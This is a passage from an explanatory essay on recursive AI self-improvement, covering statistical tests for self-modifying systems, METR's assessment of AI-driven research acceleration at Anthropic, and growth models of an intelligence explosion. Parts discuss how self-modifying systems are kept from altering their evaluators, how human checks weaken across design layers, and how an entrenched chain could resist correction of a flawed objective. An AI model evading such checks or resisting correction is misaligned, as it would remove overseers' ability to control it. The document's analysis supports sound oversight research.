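Nearly all working systems rely on tests. The simplest rule is to keep any change that scores higher, but the earlier example of 100 candidates shows how easily a change can score higher by luck. Wu and colleagues propose using one set of tests to choose a candidate and a fresh set to decide whether to adopt it. The system can't modify the evaluator or the record of how much risk it has already taken.

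They also set a total risk for the whole chain. If the limit is 5%, the first decision may carry a 2.5% risk of accepting a change that doesn't help, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42%, and so on. These risks never add up to more than 5%, however long the chain becomes. The survival probability qⁿ falls towards zero only because q stays the same, but here each decision is safer than the last.

Stricter decisions require more evidence. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues calculate that a simple test is large enough if the number of comparisons exceeds

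(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where μ is the true gain, α is the allowed risk of accepting a useless change, and β is the risk of missing a real improvement. With β at 10%, the hundredth decision needs only about twice as many comparisons as the first to detect the same gain. But detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. Smaller improvements would therefore strain the testing budget much sooner than the length of the chain would.

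Wu and colleagues tried their rule on a small problem for which they knew the right answers. A program had to choose how finely to divide a curve when estimating the area under it. It started with one setting, considered 40 random changes in turn and could keep any of them. They repeated this 2,000 times:

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs that accepted a change that didn't help | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
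|---|---|---|---|
| Short test only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Short test, then confirmation with a 5% risk each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Short test, then confirmation with a 5% risk in total | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirmation prevented many mistakes, but it improved the final result by less than two percentage points and used over eight times as many comparisons. The limit on total risk had no advantage over the simpler rule. When the researchers required more accurate answers, the short test made no mistakes either, so confirmation only added more comparisons.

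In simulations with weaker and more varied effects, the limit on total risk cut the share of runs in which the program mistakenly accepted a change from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But it led to worse final results in all four settings, because the program also rejected more of the useful changes. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented involved changes that had no effect, and the program very rarely accepted harmful changes under either rule. A designer that insists on near certainty can therefore lose more by missing improvements than it gains by avoiding damage.

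Such a chain also can't keep improving indefinitely if the evidence from each test can't exceed some fixed strength. Wu and colleagues prove that the system will then accept only a finite number of changes, because the required strength keeps rising and eventually passes what any test can supply. Larger tests can postpone this, but resetting the risk budget would give up the original guarantee.

Tests also have to remain informative as the system changes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines whether what a system learns will still hold for new cases under every model that its rule for modifying itself lets it reach. A fixed test may become too small to check this as the range of reachable designs grows.

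Some errors appear only later, so a chain of designers also needs a way to return to earlier versions. Ren and colleagues describe the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and others developed in the 1990s. It undid a system's changes to itself when they hadn't led to faster long-term gains in reward. Keeping earlier versions is more important for a system that relies on tests, which can miss mistakes, than for a proof-based machine, which must justify each change in advance.

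### How many layers help

An added layer is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the risk it brings. Suppose it makes the final model more valuable by a fraction g, keeps the objective with probability q, and produces something worthless if it fails. It raises the expected value if

q(1 + g) > 1

With q = 0.95, the layer must improve the result by more than about 5.3%. Adding checks that catch nine errors in ten raises q to 0.995, and any gain above about 0.5% is then enough.

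For example, suppose the first layer brings a gain of 20% and each further layer brings half as much as the one before. Without checks, the first two layers help, but the third, with a gain of 5%, does slightly more harm than good. With the better checks, six layers help. Real gains may follow a different pattern, but the example shows how the quality of checking could determine how many layers are useful. If a failed design can do damage, rather than just being worthless, the chain should be shorter still.

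Proof could in principle support a much longer chain, but only for properties that someone can state formally, such as whether a faster kernel always returns the same answer as the old one. Yampolskiy suspects that slightly modified code is easier to prove safe than new code. If so, small steps are safer, though a chain of small steps might take a very long time to reach a design unlike anything people have built.

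### Checking from further away

In the calculations above, checks are equally good at every layer, but people may find it harder to check designs that are further from their own. Suppose they catch 90% of errors in the first layer, and that this share halves with each later layer. The objective would then have about a 66% chance of surviving ten layers, compared with 60% with no checks and 95% with consistently good checks.

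People can avoid part of this problem by testing the final model directly. They already judge trained networks by their behaviour, without understanding the weights, and the number of design layers between people and a model does not affect whether it can prove a theorem. Those layers matter more when people need to know why the model behaves as it does, or how it will behave in untested situations. They also matter when the model is more capable than its testers. Yampolskiy notes that the problem of measuring intelligence above one's own level is still unsolved.

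Bricman suggests ways to use limited human attention more effectively. Engineers could make small changes to the instructions for a trainer of trainers to find which parts most affect the outcome, then ask people to specify those parts carefully. To compare two finished models, they could have a program search for inputs on which the models disagree, which ordinary tests might miss.

Bricman also warns that a trainer of trainers could be too stable. People's values change, and a chain that reliably produced the same kind of system might not change with them. If people found a mistake in the original objective after many generations, the chain's resistance to small disturbances could also make the mistake hard to correct.

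## How much of AI research AI systems now do

Researchers designed the experiments described so far to test whether a machine could improve itself or design a better model. AI companies also use their models every day to build the next ones. Their records of this work are a more direct test of the second premise, that AI designers can make design choices at least as well as people. The records are also evidence about whether AI already speeds up AI research.

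Published figures for the speed-up range from less than twofold to twelvefold, mostly because they measure different things. A company may count how much code its staff produce with a model's help, ask staff how much faster they work, estimate how much more a researcher gets done in total, or compare how fast its models improve now with how fast they improved before. Only the last comes close to measuring research acceleration, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the rate of AI progress.

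AI can make coding much faster while speeding up AI research as a whole by much less. Suppose a researcher spends half her day coding and the other half planning and interpreting experiments, and always needs the two in the same proportion. If a model made coding instant, she would finish the same work in half the time, which would only double her output. Her company's models might improve less than twice as fast, because her experiments would still have to wait for chips.

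### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried to measure how the pace of AI research and development had changed at Anthropic. Its staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

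Anthropic gave the evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, headcounts, code volumes, spending on AI agents and the results of staff surveys. The evaluators also held about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so the evaluators relied on Anthropic's records of how well those models performed.

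Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points per year after October 2025) / (points per year before)

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the chart's recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

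The data included three unreleased models from 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Public releases alone would have shown a weaker trend. The system card (a technical report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained its own figure was higher because it included newer models.

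### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. It also depends on one assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

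METR says it may also have overestimated the change if Anthropic was progressing unusually slowly before October 2025, because a return to a normal pace would then look like an acceleration.

A single large improvement could also look like a faster trend. Suppose the index had been rising by 15 points a year, one new model added 14 points at once, and progress otherwise continued as before. The index would rise by 29 points that year, as if the pace had nearly doubled, but by only 15 the next. Claude Mythos, a larger line of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026, is the obvious candidate for such a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi considers a one-time jump a fair reading of the public models alone, but thinks the unreleased models rule it out.

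dprkay suggests a combination of the two. If there was a jump when Mythos arrived and a steeper trend afterwards, the data fit well with a new slope 1.63 times the old one. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but it would make 1.9 a poor guide to what happens next. A few more models should help to settle this, since a jump raises the scores once and a steeper trend keeps pulling them further from the old line.

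The evaluators also used evidence other than the index, and most of those who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they disagreed. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR had thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on adding computing power. This makes it less likely that the evaluators found a doubling because they were looking for one.

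Their conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", where someone can state clearly what to do and check the result. Most tasks in AECI are of this kind. They are also the easiest tasks for laboratories to train models on, because an automatic evaluator can supply the reward, so progress on them may be faster than on open-ended work. METR gives this as another reason its figure may be too high, but also notes that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' usefulness in practice.

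### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, AI assistance may not be the cause. The company could have hired more people, bought more chips or had a lucky breakthrough. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Anthropic is using more computing power than before, but its computing power was also growing every year when progress was slower.

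Other causes are harder to exclude. METR thinks they played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One of the researchers it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the evaluators reason that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

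METR estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the number. An 80% share also means that AI's contribution is smaller than the headline suggests. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2. If AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and AI would multiply it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace had risen only to 1.3, the same share would mean that AI multiplied it by about 1.2.

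One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try many more with AI assistance. This could plausibly speed up progress, because testing more ideas usually turns up more good ones. But people still come up with the ideas, and the gain depends on having enough chips to run the extra experiments.

The employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. They also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, and the evaluators expect this to matter more soon. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". On the three-level scale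 from the first section, Anthropic is therefore well short of a closed loop in the work that matters most for a successor.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a finding depended on removed information. Readers can redraw and question the AECI chart, as dprkay did, but they can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

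Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give rivals a "roadmap" and so increase the danger METR was investigating. This concern is reasonable if the missing pages describe training methods. It is a weaker reason to withhold measurements that show how fast the company is moving without revealing its methods. Outsiders can't tell which kind of information made up most of the missing material.

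METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The evidence it saw was often open to several interpretations, and both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. So the unpublished material may support the conclusion more strongly than the public chart does, as thezvi believes, but reading it would not prove the conclusion to outsiders.

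Anthropic's interests could distort the evidence in either direction. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress could attract investors. But it had promised to take extra precautions once AI sped up its research enough, so it had a reason to prefer a lower estimate.

### Anthropic's earlier estimates

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for taking certain precautions. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, caused the speedup. Rodriguez explains that by the time this threshold is met, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to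 steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

The company's estimates approached this threshold during 2026. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview said the acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. The public version of the August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". thezvi recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 then estimated a factor of at least 1.5. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic stated in its filing ahead of a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

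METR had read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less sure that it was below the threshold. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

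METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but the reviewers think it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't read the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

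Her reading is hard to confirm because METR and the policy use slightly different baselines. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had a faster period than METR's average, the policy's ratio would be lower. More importantly, the true value could be 1.3 or 3, so estimates of 1.8 and 2.1 describe nearly the same situation. No one can measure the ratio precisely enough to reliably apply a rule that depends on whether it is above or below two.

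METR had earlier disputed the quality of the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's reviewers accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including their own tests. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is what METR found at the company later in the year.

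McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands in relation to the policy.

### What merged code can and can't measure

Anthropic has published two figures on how much of its work Claude does. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its shared software) in May 2026. Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its research in September, up from under 1% in February. The first figure doesn't show how much of the thinking behind the code was Claude's. The second measures Claude's role in research more directly, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a task that Claude leads may matter much less than one that a person leads.

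The essay also reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The multiple was 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the next quarter. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what an eightfold increase in code implies about a researcher's total output. He presents the result as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

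His simplest model is a standard formula from economics. If β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and q₁ and q₂ are the amounts of code and of other work, then research output is

Y = q₁^β × q₂^(1−β)

If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and the other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, the typical guess of people he asked, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

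The formula assumes that extra code can partly replace other work. Kwa checked whether the answer changes if it can replace less or more. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they must then code at least 23 times as fast, which frees many hours for everything else, and output rises 2.75-fold. If code can replace most other work, researchers will code nearly all day. They then need to code only about four times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and output rises about threefold. The larger speedup in the first case nearly offsets the lower usefulness of extra code, so the estimate barely depends on how well code can replace other work.

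It depends much more on the share of time spent coding, which Kwa fixed for simplicity. His formula gives these results for other shares. The third column assumes that code written with AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Growth in a researcher's output, counting every line | Growth if AI code is wordier | Growth in the pace of research, counting every line |
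|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The last column uses a rule of thumb that Kwa takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With the same chips, 2.8 times as much output from researchers makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires 3.5 times as much output. This helps explain how Anthropic could report far more code in spring and still put its overall acceleration well below a factor of two.

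The 1.83 figure for wordiness comes from an early METR trial in which some developers produced longer code when they could use AI. It is a rough estimate from only ten people, with a plausible range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase at Anthropic, because models already wrote most of the code when the total was 2.5 times the old level.

He also takes seriously the possibility that people now write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. His examples from METR include a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Such code adds as much to the total as code for an important experiment. People may also spend more time coding than is useful because they enjoy it. The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits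 the research.

If researchers needed code and other work in a fixed proportion, and spent half their time on each, they could never use more than twice as much code. So an eightfold increase in code means either that the extra code is useful in new ways or that much of it has little value. We can't tell which from the number of lines. Kwa estimates that AI multiplies the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5 through coding alone.

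### Why people misjudge their own speed

The highest figures come from staff opinion. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji, without much thought, and were rating their own work rather than the company's progress.

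Experimental evidence also suggests that people are poor at this kind of estimate. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, reports that the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

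These developers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the slowdown is little evidence of how AI tools affect developers' speed in 2026. The developers' misjudgement of the effect is more likely to have persisted, since they got its direction wrong even when they had just finished the work. Anthropic's employees have much more experience with AI tools, which may make them better judges, but no one has tested their estimates in the same way.

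METR began a second trial in August 2025 but concluded that the new data gave an unreliable signal. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected the largest benefit were probably the most reluctant, so the results would understate how useful AI is. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so the researchers could no longer tell how long each task had taken.

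The refusals are evidence that developers value the tools much more than they did a year earlier. But a trial needs people who will work both with and without AI, and as such people become rare, researchers have to rely on surveys instead. METR (2026) asked people in May how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of their work. Kwa puts the average answer at around a factor of two. METR describes surveys as a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

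### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct this work and still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

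Under the definition, people choose the problem, as they would for a human intern in a laboratory. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI chose what to measure and judged whether it had met the goal, so its announcement is weaker evidence than METR's assessment. The intervention rate is the more informative number because it runs against the company's interest in claiming success.

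The time a researcher spends supervising an agent also matters, so the number of interventions alone can't show how much time the agent saves her. If she spends ten minutes correcting an agent that then completes six hours of work, she still saves a great deal of time, but if she has to follow it closely enough to notice when it goes wrong, she may save little.

### Giving an agent a whole project

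Tests on complete research projects avoid some of these problems, because the agent has to decide what to do as well as do it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) used research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers from them. The researchers gave two such questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and asked the papers' authors to judge the results.

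The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. Authors who have spent months on a question may judge a different approach harshly, but they are also best able to notice when an experiment misses the point of the question.

The pattern matches what Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview in April, that the gains were more in engineering than in judgement. It also resembles the earlier finding that experts rated a language model's research ideas highly before they were tried, but the ideas lost their lead once people carried them out. Stronger models have appeared since Kirgis and colleagues ran their test, so the results describe mid-2026 better than the end of the year.

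### Which tasks people still do

The evidence supports a rough division of the work:

| Task | Who does it in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Mostly models, with people supervising | Anthropic's figures for merged code |
| Carrying out a well-defined experiment | Models, often with human help | OpenAI's rate of intervention, and the engineering in the two NeurIPS projects |
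| Improving parts of the training process | Mostly people with AI assistance, with some early autonomous work | Interviews by METR |
| Making the most important changes to training | People with AI assistance | METR's conclusion, as McCandlish describes it |
| Choosing which questions to study | People | OpenAI's definition of its research intern |
| Judging whether a result answers the question | People | The authors' rejection of both NeurIPS results |

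The second premise of the layered argument therefore holds for many small decisions inside an experiment, such as how to organise a program or fix an error. It has much less support for the decisions that determine which successor a company builds. A direct test would give skilled researchers and AI agents the same chips and budget, let each group choose its own experiments, and compare the resulting models. The figures in this section mostly come from people and models working together, so they can't replace that comparison.

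The division of work may also change faster than researchers can measure it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. The easiest tests to build use tasks whose answers a program can check, and companies have been quickest to hand those tasks over to AI systems. It may take months to learn whether a model chooses good experiments, because researchers have to see whether the experiments lead to a better model.

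## Whether improvements compound

A better tool can speed up research once without causing it to keep accelerating. Suppose a laboratory adopts a coding agent that triples its research effort, and the agent never improves again. Progress jumps, but if ideas get harder to find, it slowly returns to its old rate, continuing from a more advanced point. For research to keep accelerating, each successor has to speed up the work on the next one.

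According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system brings "recursive gain" if it helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets more out of the same resources. For improvements to compound, these gains must continue along a whole sequence of systems. Progress can accelerate for a while even as ideas get harder to find, if AI researchers speed up more than enough to make up for the extra work. For example, if the next improvement takes 50% more work but AI researchers do the work three times as fast, it arrives in half the time.

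### The growth model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of software, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Let R be research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra research effort immediately speeds up progress. If new researchers partly duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. Dividing the rate of improvement by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, the growth rate falls as software improves.

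Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

If a laboratory permanently doubles its research effort, its software eventually becomes 2^r times as good as it would otherwise have been.

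The table works through three cases, with β set to 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months:

| r | First four doublings, in months | Software level after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | 13 times the start |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 32 times |
| 1.3 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 | About 11,000 times |

When r is 0.7, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is 1.3, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 5.3 years. That is physically impossible, so some limit would have to slow growth before then. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in a finite system to usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising explosively for a time and then flattening. The curve could still flatten far above today's level.

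In this model, full automation leads to an explosion only if r is above 1, whereas Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat automation as a separate condition from "self-sustaining acceleration", which they define as AI progress that keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute.

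### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, and assume that research effort triples too. That gives an r of 1, which is on the boundary.

Other published rates of software progress give very different answers. Cunningham and colleagues list most of them, and Genewein and colleagues cite the estimate of six. The last column keeps the assumption that effort triples each year:

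| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement in software | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Progress across many benchmarks | 6 times | 1.6 |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

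The figures for effort are no more certain. Outsiders have had little reliable data on training compute since 2024, and published headcounts include staff who do no research. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI agents for research, but that spending has grown very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher spending roughly $600 a day on coding agents by late August, up from almost nothing in February. At that rate, the total would come to $150,000 over 250 working days.

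If this spending now makes research effort grow fivefold each year while software still triples, r is only about 0.7. But the formula assumes steady growth, so it is least reliable when a feedback loop is starting.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that some algorithmic improvements work much better in large models than in small ones. Part of the progress credited to better ideas would then depend on having more chips. An r estimated from years when computing power grew rapidly might not hold for a laboratory that stopped buying chips.

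### Whether the loop is strong enough now

The simple version of the model assumes that AI supplies all the research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities instead:

strength of the loop = r × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of software progress)

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the result exceeds 1. In the data, a doubling of effective computing power, whether from more chips or better software, adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability. With r at 1, reaching the threshold of 1 requires those 4.5 points to roughly double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

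One estimate puts the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point on the index. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. The index had risen by about 16 points since February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI was close to zero, and a 9% gain per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and research needs chips as well as labour, so the true average is probably lower than 9%.

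But an average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points produced a gain of about 17%, measured the same way, and the loop has already passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The conclusion depends just as much on r. With a gain of 9% per point, the loop's strength is about 0.56 if r is 1 and about 1.2 if r is 2.1, the value implied by the fastest estimate of software progress. In a note that METR (2026) published, two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for deciding whether an explosion has begun.

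A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up research enough to bring another 0.5%, which brings another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. The loop's strength, k, is the size of each improvement relative to the one before it, here 0.5. In this model, a loop with k below 1 eventually multiplies the growth that outside inputs produce by 1/(1 − k). A strength of 0.5 would double the pace of progress, but only for as long as companies kept adding people and chips. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop only half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

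### The work that stays slow

Speeding up some of the work in AI research makes the rest matter more. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when a share p of the work goes s times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does 60% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Doing that 60% instantly would raise the figure only to 2.5. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 90% of the work would instead raise it to 5.3. Progress in AI research therefore depends much more on AI learning new kinds of research task than on it getting faster at familiar ones.

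The same arithmetic applies to the parts of a training process. Suppose two algorithms each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Improving it can't reduce the total computing power needed by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress looks self-sustaining until the algorithm that AI can't improve accounts for most of the computing power used. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. A kernel that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

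Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that can reach only the low-hanging apples. The farmer gets a good harvest from it but still needs a ladder for the rest. A taller robot would reach more apples, so the comparison allows for continued progress. But it also implies that a burst of improvements after a new model arrives is weak evidence that the bursts will continue.

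The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some idea of how much work each gain takes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and the contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the contest. METR also had six AI models try to improve a version from March 2026 with a budget of up to $10,000. People had already found many of the easier improvements by then, so this is a hard test, but a system that improves itself would keep facing the same difficulty.

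### Chips for experiments

Amdahl's law treats the mix of tasks as fixed, but researchers can change it. With more time to think, they might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The largest disagreement about the loop is probably over how far this can go, because experiments use so much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 on the final training runs for its models and most of the rest on experiments.

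The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects automated researchers to do about 50 times as much work per week as human ones. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes his reasoning that AI already works at about ten times human speed and wouldn't stop at night or at weekends. To see what 50 times the labour would be worth, let L be research labour and E the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1 and equally important. A standard formula from economics is

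R = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(L × E). If labour rises to 50 and the chips stay the same, the results are:

| How well labour replaces experiments | σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 0.5 | 2.0 times |
| Moderately | 1 | 7.1 times |
| Easily | 2 | 16 times |

In the first row, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, while in the last row, automation would greatly speed up research even with no additional chips.

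Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and chips, but got inconclusive results. A major difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Clever researchers can save a great deal of computing power if they can test an idea on a small model, but if the test has to be near full size, research takes more computing power with each generation of models. Better software helps in both cases because it also reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

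Laboratories could learn more by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Data could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data, such as better filtering and better tasks for reinforcement learning. Filtering may be a one-time gain, but AI could help build new training tasks, and Patel expects automated engineers to build them on a huge scale.

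### Time, chips and power

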